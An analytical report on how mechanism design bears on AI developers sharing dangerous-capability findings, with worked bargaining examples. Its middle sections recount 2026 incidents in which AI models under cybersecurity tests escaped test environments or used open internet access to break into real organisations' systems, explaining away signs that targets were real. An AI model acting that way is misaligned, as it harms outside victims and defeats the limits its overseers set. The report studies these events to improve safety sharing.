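# Truthful sharing of dangerous-capability findings between AI developers: what mechanism design shows to be possible

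## The sharing problem and the terms needed to state it

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for group decisions when members hold private information and may misreport it, as in auctions, votes and house sales. The companies that build the most capable AI models face a problem of the same form. They test each model for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to design a biological weapon, and they record incidents in which a model or a safeguard failed. These findings often bear on what competitors should do, but disclosing them can lose a company customers or money, or get it into legal trouble. Mechanism design offers theorems about when some set of rules could bring about honest disclosure and when no set of rules could. Economists proved these theorems for trade, auctions and public projects, so applying them to AI developers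 is an inference that holds only as far as developers meet the theorems' assumptions.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two leading AI developers, announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

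Suppose only one of them had run the tests. The other would then have a model that might have the same ability, with no safeguard against that use and no particular reason to build one. The first could fix this with a phone call, but doing so would also reveal to a competitor how far its own model had advanced, point the competitor toward a promising line of research, and increase the number of people who could leak a dangerous fact. Anthropic had faced an easier choice in July, when its researchers used a model to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described both in detail.

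### What developers can share, and who gains

In this report, a finding is what a developer learns from a test or an incident about a dangerous capability, a flaw in safeguards or a failure of its own systems. The balance of gains and losses from disclosing a finding depends on which of these it concerns.

A capability result is a statement that a model performed a dangerous task under stated conditions. Sharing it gives rivals a reason to run the same test and reveals information about the developer's own progress. That information can also spread beyond the original recipients. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) examines what the British and American government AI safety institutes should share with their counterparts abroad, and warns that leaked test results could steer competitors or malicious actors toward research they would otherwise have ignored.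 It places results that circulate before a model's release in the most sensitive of three classes, and the same results after release in the middle class. Developers presumably share this worry and also have a commercial reason to fear leaks.

A flaw in safeguards might be a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for a flaw-reporting system, points out that the same flaw often affects several models or providers at once. A rival can therefore benefit immediately from learning about it. Disclosure is risky for a developer until it has repaired its own model. After that, the main thing it loses by disclosing is the advantage of selling a repaired product while its competitor still sells a flawed one.

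Disclosing an incident probably hurts a developer more than disclosing any other finding, because it can bring lawsuits and regulators as well as bad publicity. Silence about incidents is also the most wasteful. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among security priorities. It also reports that failures one organisation discovers often stay unknown to others until they recur. Several of its contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to developers and has a commercial interest in some of the recommendations. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports a case in which four developers separately disclosed breaches that Irregular, the vendor involved, regarded as a single issue.

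Developers can also share the test methods that produce findings. The recipient can run a method on its own model and learn something the giver does not know. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing improves the detection of dangerous behaviour and avoids blind spots specific to one laboratory. But a method that draws out a dangerous capability works equally well for someone who wants to use that capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) therefore treats some capability assessment as an area of mutual interest, and methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities as potentially too sensitive to share.

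A developer's exposure cost is what it loses by disclosing a finding, whether through rivals' gain, liability, regulation or damage to its reputation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Felstead adds that antitrust law may deter competitors from cooperating on safety even where their fear of it is unfounded.

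### The model

Number the developers from 1 to n. Developer i holds a signal sᵢ, its private information, which here means the content of its findings. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the developers' reports into a decision d and a set of payments. The decision might be to patch a component, to delay a release, or to pass a finding to some developers and not to others. Developer i ends up with

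vᵢ(d; s₁, …, sₙ) − cᵢ − pᵢ

where vᵢ is its gain from the decision, cᵢ its exposure cost and pᵢ the amount it pays, which is negative if it receives money.

*Interdependent Public Projects* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) presents the nearest published model. A community chooses among projects such as a bridge, a library and a train station, and each member's value for each project depends on every member's signal. The model has no exposure cost. It also assumes that everyone knows the functions vᵢ and that only the signals are private. That is a strong assumption for AI developers, since a company seldom knows how much a month's delay would cost its competitor.

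Values are private when each party's gain depends only on its own signal, and interdependent when it also depends on the other parties' signals. Suppose developers A and B use the same safeguard and can rebuild it only by working together, which would take each of them time worth 6. Each has tested the safeguard, and its signal is the harm from the flaws it found, which is 8 for A and 2 for B. If the flaws come from the way each developer installed the safeguard, each suffers only from the flaws it found itself, and values are private. If the flaws are in the shared design, each suffers from all of them, so values are interdependent and the rebuild spares each developer a harm of 10.

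| | A's gain from a rebuild | B's gain from a rebuild | Sum | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private values | 8 − 6 = 2 | 2 − 6 = −4 | −2 | No rebuild |
| Interdependent values | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 | Rebuild |

With private values, B knows from its own tests that it would lose 4 from a rebuild. With interdependent values, B cannot work out its own gain, because it loses 4 if A has found nothing and gains 4 if A's signal is 8. The mechanism therefore has to collect B's signal, rather than B's estimate of what the rebuild is worth to it, and calculate the value from everyone's reports. *Fair Division with Interdependent Values* (2023) gives the classic illustration, an auction of land where each bidder knows something different about the oil underneath. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one party's signal stays at 1, but the best project changes when the signals of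 the other two rise from 0 to 2.

An exposure cost can stop A from sharing. If values are interdependent and A would lose 6 by disclosing its flaws, perhaps because they are in a product already on the market, its gain of 4 becomes a loss of 2. A then keeps quiet, although sharing would still leave the two companies better off by 2 in total. A payment of 3 from B to A would leave each with a gain of 1, but B would have to promise the payment before seeing the finding.

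### What a good mechanism has to achieve

A mechanism is truthful, or incentive compatible, if no party can gain by misreporting when the others report honestly. The weaker version of this condition requires it to hold only on average over the signals the others might hold, while the stronger version, called ex-post truthfulness, requires it for every possible combination of those signals.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972 (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007). Roger Myerson, who shared the Nobel prize with him, gave a trading example in his prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), that separates the two strengths. A seller values an object at either 0 or 80, a buyer values it at either 100 or 20, and all combinations are equally likely. Suppose a mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is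 higher, sets the price halfway between them. A seller with a value of 0 then expects a profit of 30 from reporting honestly and 45 from claiming 80, so the rule is not truthful.

Under Myerson's revised rule, trade is certain, at a price of 50, when the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is 100. In the other two cases where trade is worthwhile, it happens only five times in six, at a price of 20 if the seller reports 0 and 80 if the seller reports 80. A seller with a value of 0 now expects 33.33 from either honesty or lying, which is just enough for truthfulness on average. But if that seller learned beforehand that the buyer's value was 100, they would expect 50 from honesty and about 67 from lying, so the rule fails the ex-post test. This matters for developers, who may well have some idea of what their rivals have found.

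A stronger requirement is that honesty be best even when others lie. When values are interdependent, mechanisms generally cannot meet it. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) explains why for auctions: one bidder's false report can lead the auctioneer to overcharge another. In the shared safeguard example, suppose A has found nothing but reports 5. If B honestly reports 2, the reported harm of 7 exceeds the cost of 6, so the rebuild goes ahead and B loses 4. B would have done better to report 0.

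A decision is efficient if it maximises the sum of the parties' gains, given everything they jointly know. This standard is demanding because it compares the result with what the parties could achieve if nobody had secrets. The sum includes exposure costs, though some of them cancel out. If disclosure drives customers from A to B, B gains part of what A loses, whereas a fine that A pays to a regulator is a loss to the group. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) distinguishes six concepts of efficiency, according to when one measures the parties' welfare and whether one counts the need for honest reporting as a constraint. Even the best rule that meets this constraint can miss worthwhile exchanges.

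The participation constraint requires that no party does worse by joining than by staying out. Its force depends on the date at which a party makes the comparison. Take a developer that can join a pool, an arrangement in which every member both gives and receives findings, for a fee of 3:

- Before testing (ex ante), it expects the other members' findings to be worth 4 on average, and it joins.
- After seeing its own result (interim), it knows that its model lacks the kind of flaw the pool mostly deals with. It now expects a benefit of 1 and would rather stay out.
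- After all results are known (ex post), it may turn out that nobody found anything, in which case the fee bought nothing.

A mechanism that passes the ex-post test for every combination of results also passes the two earlier tests, since gains that are never negative cannot average below zero. A mechanism can pass the earlier tests and still fail the ex-post one, so developers have more mechanisms to choose from if they sign an agreement before they test their models than if they sign afterwards. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) examines how far contracts can secure efficiency when the parties have private information, and how this depends on when they commit.

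Budget balance means that the payments among the parties sum to zero, with no outside subsidy. This condition is hard to combine with the others. For private values, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is a general method for achieving both efficiency and honesty. It charges each party for the loss its report imposes on the others. If A's signal in the private-values row of the table is raised to 12, A gains 6 from a rebuild and B loses 4, so the rebuild is efficient. The mechanism charges A 4. If that money went to B as compensation, B could report a signal of 1 instead of 2 and collect 5. To keep B honest, the money has to go to someone other than A or B, so the budget does not balance.

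Developers could share findings under many kinds of rules, including auctions, committees and long negotiations. The revelation principle, which Myerson and several other economists discovered independently, lets us reason about all of them at once. It says that any outcome rational parties reach in equilibrium under some set of rules can also be reached under a rule that asks each party for its private information and gives it no reason to lie. Suppose that under the original rules A does best by reporting 5 when its signal is 8. A trustworthy mediator could instead hear the 8 in confidence, enter 5 on A's behalf, and carry out the result under those rules. A would gain nothing by lying to the mediator, since the mediator already makes the report that is best for A. So if no truthful mechanism can reach some goal, no mechanism can, and a theorem about honest reporting to a mediator can rule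 out every kind of negotiation.

### How a finding differs from an ordinary good

A developer that shares a finding still has it and gives up only exclusive possession. In a bargain over a finding, the exposure cost is therefore what the developer loses by sharing, just as a person who sells land loses the use of it. Because another copy of a finding costs almost nothing to make, it would be efficient to share a useful finding with every developer if exposure costs and the danger of leaks were zero.

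A pool can still keep findings from non-members, or from some of its members, so the findings resemble what economists call club goods. Cohen and colleagues constructed a case with interdependent values in which no truthful mechanism can guarantee a better result than picking a project at random if everyone may use whatever the group builds. A mechanism that can exclude some members can always secure at least a quarter of the greatest possible total value, provided, roughly, that a rise in a member's own signal adds less to its value when the others' signals are already high. Excluding an AI developer, though, could leave it with a dangerous model and no warning.

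The other peculiarity is that the report is itself the thing of value. In an oil auction, a bidder can reveal its geological survey while the auctioneer still holds the land and can sell it to whoever pays. But a developer that describes its finding has already delivered it. The recipient cannot judge the finding's worth before seeing it and has little reason to pay afterwards. A mediator who holds all reports until the payments are in would only partly solve this, because every recipient of an instruction to patch a particular component can infer that somebody found a flaw there. If the mediator is also a regulator, reporting to it may itself create an exposure cost, which the simple form of the revelation principle leaves out.

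### Efficiency among developers and benefit to the public

The sum that defines efficiency includes only the developers. In the private-values row of the table, a rebuild leaves the two companies worse off by 2 in total, so an efficient mechanism rejects it. If the rebuild would also spare the public harm worth 5, rejecting it is worse for society but still efficient under this definition. A pool might even raise its members' total by helping them hide flaws from customers and regulators.

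Gekker and colleagues describe a gap of this kind in security spending, where each further layer of protection costs a company more while much of the benefit goes to society at large. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, formally derives a related gap in a model where one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise industry profit. The provider may invest less than would maximise either industry profit or market welfare, because it does not collect all the surplus from its investment. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as bad advice to customers, but does not include catastrophic risks or the exchange of findings. It therefore supports the general distinction but provides no estimate for dangerous capabilities.

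More disclosure can also be worse for the public, because a leaked finding can help an attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government on what to reveal about the cryptographic weaknesses and when. In the model, a government is outside the group of developers but can change what they do. It can raise or lower their exposure costs through liability and reporting rules, or add outside money, which a balanced budget rules out.

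## What one developer's finding tells another

The safeguard example assumed that values were interdependent. We need evidence to tell whether this is true of real findings, and whether signals are correlated, meaning that a finding by A makes it more likely that B also has something to find. Either property can hold without the other. Flaws in a shared safeguard harm both developers even when the number A found doesn't help predict the number B found. Two developers may also make the same mistake in separate systems, in which case each could learn all it needs from its own records. But until B checks its records, A's finding is valuable to it as a reason to check them.

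The best evidence on both properties comes from the summer of 2026, when four developers learned that models undergoing security tests had broken into the real systems of outside organisations.

### From Hugging Face to Anthropic

On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had compromised part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion itself. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models responsible were ones it had been testing internally for hacking ability.

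OpenAI's later technical report describes how the two companies worked this out. The intrusion took place between July 11 and 13. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity from a test, but nothing yet linked the activity to Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, and OpenAI could not tell how serious its alert was without Hugging Face's part. This is a clear case of interdependent values, although Hugging Face was a victim, not a competitor, and had good reason to help anyone who might identify the intruder.

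OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led staff to the same kind of test, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected service offline and added restrictions. It resumed the tests on July 7, and the models reached the internet the next day. The report concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. News of a similar event at another developer might have led staff to read the June alert differently. Anthropic's models had already broken into outside systems during tests, but Anthropic had not noticed and so could not have reported it.

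According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing its own records on July 23 in response to OpenAI's announcement and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation, and the earliest dated from April. On July 27 Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the testing company that had built the environments. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic published its account on July 30 and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

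Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Problems this rare give a developer little reason to comb through old records unless something suggests that they are there. A simple calculation shows how much a rival's disclosure can change this. Suppose a review costs 10 and finding an incident is worth 100, because the developer can then warn the victim and fix the fault. There is a one in ten chance that some common fault affects the whole industry. If it does, each developer has an undetected incident with probability 0.5, and if it does not, with probability 0.01. The chance that developer B has an incident is then

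0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059

so a review is worth 5.9 on average and B does not bother. Now A discloses an incident. The probability of a common fault rises to 0.05 / 0.059, or about 0.85, and B's own chance of having an incident rises to about 0.43. A review is now worth about 43, more than four times its cost. If A had instead reported a thorough search that found nothing, the value of B's review would have fallen to about 3.6. Economists call signals linked in this way affiliated, and the link can also help a mechanism check one party's report against another's.

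Anthropic's review fits this pattern only loosely, because the two companies' incidents had different causes. OpenAI's models had defeated the controls on their test environment, whereas Anthropic's models had an internet connection that had been left open by mistake. OpenAI's disclosure therefore suggested only that a supposedly sealed test might not be sealed. It may have worked mainly by drawing Anthropic's attention to a risk that Anthropic could have thought of anyway. If so, the disclosure would still be valuable to Anthropic, but the episode would be poor evidence that the two companies' signals were correlated.

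### The shared evaluator

The evidence for correlation is much stronger among the companies that used Irregular. On July 29, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website during Irregular's tests. OpenAI thus learned this through a competitor and a supplier, eight days after its own first disclosure. It made the finding public on August 4 (OpenAI, 2026).

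Meta confirmed a similar case on August 5, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that Meta had learned of it from Irregular. On September 18, Google confirmed three incidents from May after the Wall Street Journal had written about them, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. If Google was among them, it knew for about seven weeks before saying anything publicly.

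Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains what these cases had in common. Irregular had unintentionally left internet access available in a test environment, and the name it had invented for a fictional target happened to match a real domain. Models from several developers mistook the real site for part of the exercise. Irregular says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run, after hundreds of steps. Irregular was the company best placed to see the whole pattern, but it says it timed its account to follow its customers' public statements, which let them decide when to reveal their parts of it.

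The extent of the common cause is less certain. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different scenario. Customers warned about one faulty scenario will check the runs that used it, but if they are told that internet access may have been open more widely, they have to check every run.

Anthropic's first search was incomplete. On September 9 Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July review had relied on an AI agent to search the records, and it had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review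 found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The wider search was more than 3,000 times as large as the first, so this result suggests that knowing where to look helped more than searching on a larger scale.

For the incidents with published dates, the delay before the developer learned of them varied widely:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Delay | How it learned |
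|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | About a week | Its own alert, combined with Hugging Face's evidence |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | July 23–24 | About three months for the earliest | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Google's three | May | Late July at the latest, if Irregular's notice reached it | At most about three months | Possibly Irregular's notice |
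| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | About seven months | Preparing transcripts for METR |

Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps others manage software vulnerabilities, was surprised by how long the developers took. She told Osmonbekov (*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026) that they should have been monitoring the models in real time.

A second evaluator noticed its problem much faster. The UK government's AI Security Institute began a test on July 25, four days after OpenAI's first announcement, and deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the institute later identified 19 events in which models went beyond what it had authorised. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved models from another developer. In one of the two, OpenAI's model used something that the other developer's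 agent had left exposed online. The institute's security monitoring caught the activity on July 28, and staff contained it within about an hour. OpenAI's disclosure had not prevented a similar problem, and there is no sign that it led to the quick detection.

### Faults in the tests and faults in the models

A common supplier can make developers' findings correlated even if their models have nothing in common. A developer that uses a different supplier then learns little from another developer's finding. But if the models share a tendency that leads to the kind of incident reported, every developer should take notice.

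Irregular favours the first reading. It argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, since the real site had weak security and most leading models could easily have exploited it. Irregular has an interest both in presenting the matter as a narrow fault that has been repaired and in taking the blame off its customers' products.

In July Anthropic took a broadly similar view, describing its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers had rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. They concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated version of one situation, Claude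 Mythos 5, the model that worried them most, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic looked for the cause in its training but did not find a single one.

None of this establishes that other developers' models have the same tendency. A few good outcomes are also weak evidence about what a model usually does. One of Anthropic's models stopped an attack on its own, but when the researchers reran that case from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. Google says that Gemini stopped each time it determined that it had entered a real company's systems, which is similarly weak evidence that Gemini behaves better.

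The change of view also shows that a truthful report can mislead its recipients. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's July account was dishonest, but a competitor that relied on it might have repaired its test environments and left its training unchanged. A mechanism can give a developer reason to report its signal accurately but can't ensure that the signal is correct, so recipients also need later corrections.

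### How much the chain of disclosures proves

Anthropic's case is good evidence that one disclosure made another developer's search more worthwhile, because Anthropic began its review within two days of OpenAI's announcement and named it as the reason. Meta's case and OpenAI's second one came to light through a warning from Irregular, a shared supplier. They are useful evidence of a common cause but show little about how developers respond to a rival's announcement.

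There is also no comparison group. Every large developer heard the news on July 21, so nobody knows how many would have reviewed their records that summer without it. The published cases are a biased sample too, because a developer that searched and found nothing had little reason to say so. In the calculation above, news that a search had found nothing would still have been useful to the other developers.

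Publicity is another possible explanation for what the companies did. Reuters reports that a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, and that the White House had invited the leading companies to discuss a voluntary testing framework. Under that much scrutiny, a developer might search its records for fear that someone else would find the problem first. An analyst told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in the leading models and would lose the developers business. Both reports suggest that the exposure cost is substantial, but neither estimates it.

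The first disclosure also came after the victim had found and announced the intrusion, and the victim's records contained the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep its part secret, so its announcement is weak evidence that a developer would volunteer a finding nobody else could trace. Google and Meta made their confirmations after press reports. Anthropic's disclosure of July 30 is a better test of voluntary reporting, since the organisations it had reached had noticed nothing. But Anthropic had already told Irregular, which worked for its competitors and could see the same fault in their tests.

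### Testing each other's models

A year earlier, in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had tried a more deliberate exchange. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their results on August 27. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), the aim was to understand problems that each company's own tests might have missed. The tests looked for misalignment and a tendency to make up facts, among other things.

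The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was better aligned than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulations of misuse.

Anthropic could learn about its own products, as well as OpenAI's, from the result for o3. A developer that tests only its own models can track whether they improve, but it cannot know whether a remaining fault is common to all developers or one that a competitor has already learned to avoid. The results are also a reason not to treat a company's models as a single unit when estimating correlation. Some OpenAI models did better than Anthropic's and others did worse, so a finding about one OpenAI model would have been a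 poor guide to another.

The exercise avoided most of what makes sharing hard. The models were already on the market, so the tests could reveal little about unreleased work. Both companies published on the same day, so neither had to hand over its results first and hope the other would follow. The exercise is good evidence that developers can learn from each other's methods, but weak evidence that they would exchange the results they most want to keep private.

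### Weaknesses found separately

Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses in their December 2026 joint statement while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so any sufficiently capable model might find them. Both companies most likely found them because their models had reached similar levels of ability at about the same time, and no faulty supplier connected their findings.

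This kind of correlation also makes a finding informative about people outside the group. If only one company had succeeded, its result might have reflected an unusual model or a lucky line of research. A second success makes it more likely that a third party can do the same. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too. They are moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 to newer cryptographic standards that the weaknesses do not affect. They had previously expected to finish several years from now. The benefit of moving early depends on how soon an attacker might make the same discovery, and each company's finding helps the other estimate that.

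The statement does not disclose whether the companies found the same weaknesses, or whether they showed the details to each other or only to the US government. If the weaknesses were the same, anyone who received both findings could use each to confirm the other. If they were different, each company knew of a danger that the other had missed, and an exchange would have been worth much more to both.

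## Why bargaining over a finding can fail: the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem and its extensions

As the shared safeguard example showed, a payment from a competitor can make a developer willing to share a costly finding. But the two companies have to agree on a price, and each can gain by misrepresenting private information that affects it.

The easiest case to start with is private values. Suppose one developer, the holder, has a method for testing whether a model can carry out a well-known kind of cyberattack, and knows what it would lose by sharing the method. The receiver, a competitor, understands what the method does and knows how much work having it would save. Neither company knows what the other stands to gain or lose, and finding out would not change its own gain or loss.

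### The theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any procedure can ensure that an object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. For findings, the seller's value corresponds to the holder's exposure cost, c, and the buyer's value to the receiver's gain, v. The model makes these assumptions:

- There is one holder, one receiver and a single finding, which the holder either shares or keeps.
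- Each party knows its own figure but only the probability distribution of the other's.
- The two figures are independent, and each can lie anywhere in some interval, with no gaps.
- Both parties are risk neutral, and money is worth the same to them whether or not they make a deal.
- Each party can refuse to take part after learning its own figure, which is the interim participation constraint.
- No outsider adds money.

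Suppose also that the intervals overlap, so that nobody can be sure beforehand whether sharing is worthwhile. Then no truthful mechanism can make the holder share in exactly the cases where v exceeds c. By the revelation principle, no other form of negotiation can do this either, including talks that go on for months. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000), a survey of the field, explains that if both parties discount the future at the same rate, a late agreement is equivalent to an immediate agreement that is less likely to happen. Some of the loss may therefore come as delay, which could be serious when the finding is a warning.

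### Why honesty costs more than the deal is worth

The proof adds up the payments a mechanism must make to keep each party honest. Let c and v each be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and suppose the holder shares whenever v is greater than c.

A holder with a cost of 0.50 could claim a cost of 0.51. It would then share whenever v exceeds 0.51, which happens 49% of the time, and each time its true cost would be 0.01 lower than the cost it claimed. It would therefore expect 0.0049 more than a holder whose cost really is 0.51. To keep it honest, the mechanism has to give it at least that much more for telling the truth. The same argument applies at every step up to a cost of 1, where the holder never shares and needs to gain nothing. Adding up the steps, a holder with cost c must expect a gain of at least

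∫ (1 − x) dx from c to 1 = (1 − c)²/2

Economists call this an information rent, and it averages 1/6 over all possible costs. A receiver can understate its gain in the same way, so a receiver with gain v must expect at least v²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together, the two parties must therefore receive at least 1/3 on average. But efficient sharing produces a total gain of v − c when that is positive and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

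For other distributions, the smallest sufficient subsidy is an integral over the values of x where the two intervals overlap. The integrand is the probability that the holder's cost is below x times the probability that the receiver's gain is above x. Both probabilities are positive throughout that range, so the subsidy is positive too.

Ausubel and colleagues reach the same result through the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. When sharing is worthwhile, the receiver pays c and the holder collects v. Each gains v − c, the whole benefit of the deal, so neither has a reason to lie. But the mediator pays out v − c more than it takes in.

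### How much the best rule achieves

Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out the best rule that needs no subsidy. In the uniform case, the holder shares only if the receiver's gain exceeds the exposure cost by at least 1/4. This rule loses only the least valuable deals and keeps 84% of the possible gains. They also showed that a broker who controls the exchange and maximises its own profit would allow a deal only when the difference is at least 1/2, which is a reason for caution about leaving the exchange of findings to a commercial intermediary.

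| Rule in the uniform case | When the holder shares | Average total gain | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | v is above c | 1/6, or about 0.167 | 1/6 |
| Best rule without a subsidy | v is at least c + 1/4 | 9/64, or about 0.141 | None |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | c is below 1/2 and v is above it | 1/8, or 0.125 | None |
| Profit-maximising broker | v is at least c + 1/2 | 1/12, or about 0.083, including the broker's profit | None |

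A simple game can reach the expected gain of 9/64. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a negotiation in which the holder and the receiver submit sealed offers and, if the receiver's is higher, trade at a price that depends on both. When the price is halfway between the offers, the game has an equilibrium in which a holder with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a receiver with gain v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. With a cost of 0.3 and a gain of 0.5, the holder asks for 0.45 and the receiver offers about 0.42, so they make no deal, although sharing would have produced a combined gain of 0.2.

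Once the offers are revealed, both parties can work out whether they have missed a deal that would benefit both. With probability 7/32 they have, and the rule then requires them to walk away from it anyway. Ausubel and colleagues regard this need for commitment as a weakness of the approach. Keeping the commitment would be especially hard for AI developers, whose staff could call each other again the next day. But if they expect a second round, each has more reason to hold out in the first.

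*Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021) proves that, with private values, the better of two simple procedures secures at least 10% of the ideal gains, whatever the distributions of those values. In one procedure the seller names a take-it-or-leave-it price, and in the other the buyer does.

Relaxing the assumptions can also help. If the holder's cost is never above 1 and the receiver's gain is never below 1, a fixed price of 1 always works. A fixed price can also work when the distributions have gaps. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a price of 2 produces a sale exactly when one is worthwhile. Exposure costs may sometimes have such gaps, because a disclosure either leads to a lawsuit or doesn't. Adding even a small chance of every value in between restores the impossibility, although the fixed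 price would then fail only rarely.

The theorem also assumes that both parties are risk neutral. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk averse, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. A small developer that one lawsuit could ruin might fit one of these conditions better than a large one. Efficient trade can also be possible when the parties' signals are correlated, as a later section explains.

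### When only the holder knows what the finding is worth

A receiver often cannot value a finding before seeing it, because its gain depends on how serious the finding is. Values are then interdependent, and bargaining can fail much more badly. The classic treatment is *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which studies used cars whose quality is known to sellers but not to buyers. In a later essay, *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"* (2003), Akerlof traced the problem to the horse trader who wonders whether to want a horse that its owner is so willing to sell.

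The following example uses the ratio of values from Akerlof's model and is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI developers. A holder has a finding whose severity, t, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The holder loses t by disclosing it, and the receiver gains 1.5t. Sharing therefore always produces a net gain of t/2, or 0.25 on average. Both companies know this, but only the holder knows t.

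Suppose the receiver offers a price of 0.8. Holders of findings more severe than 0.8 refuse, because disclosure would cost them more than they would be paid. The remaining findings have an average severity of 0.4 and are worth an average of 0.6 to the receiver, which loses 0.2 per finding on average. If it cuts its offer to 0.6, holders of findings between 0.6 and 0.8 drop out too, and the rest are worth an average of 0.45. At any price p up to 1, the findings on offer are worth 0.75p on average, and at any price above 1 they are worth 0.75. The receiver loses at every price, so the holder shares nothing, although sharing would always have been worthwhile.

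Suppose instead that the finding is worth 1.2 to the receiver whatever its severity. The holder's cost is still uniform between 0 and 1, and sharing is still always worthwhile. Any price between 1 and 1.2 now brings about every deal, because the receiver learns nothing about its own gain from the holder's acceptance. Certainty that a deal is worthwhile is therefore enough to make efficient bargaining possible when values are private, but it may not be enough when they are interdependent.

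Arrangements more complex than a single price, such as a menu of prices or sharing some findings only with a certain probability, achieve nothing in cases like this one. Ausubel and colleagues show this using the analysis of such mechanisms in Samuelson's (1984) *Bargaining under asymmetric information*. The reason is again rents. To share a finding of severity x, the holder needs x to cover its exposure cost. But holders with milder findings, who make up a proportion x of all holders, could then claim a severity of x, and the rents that keep them honest add another x to the receiver's average payment. The receiver therefore pays 2x for something worth 1.5x, whichever findings the mechanism tries to include.

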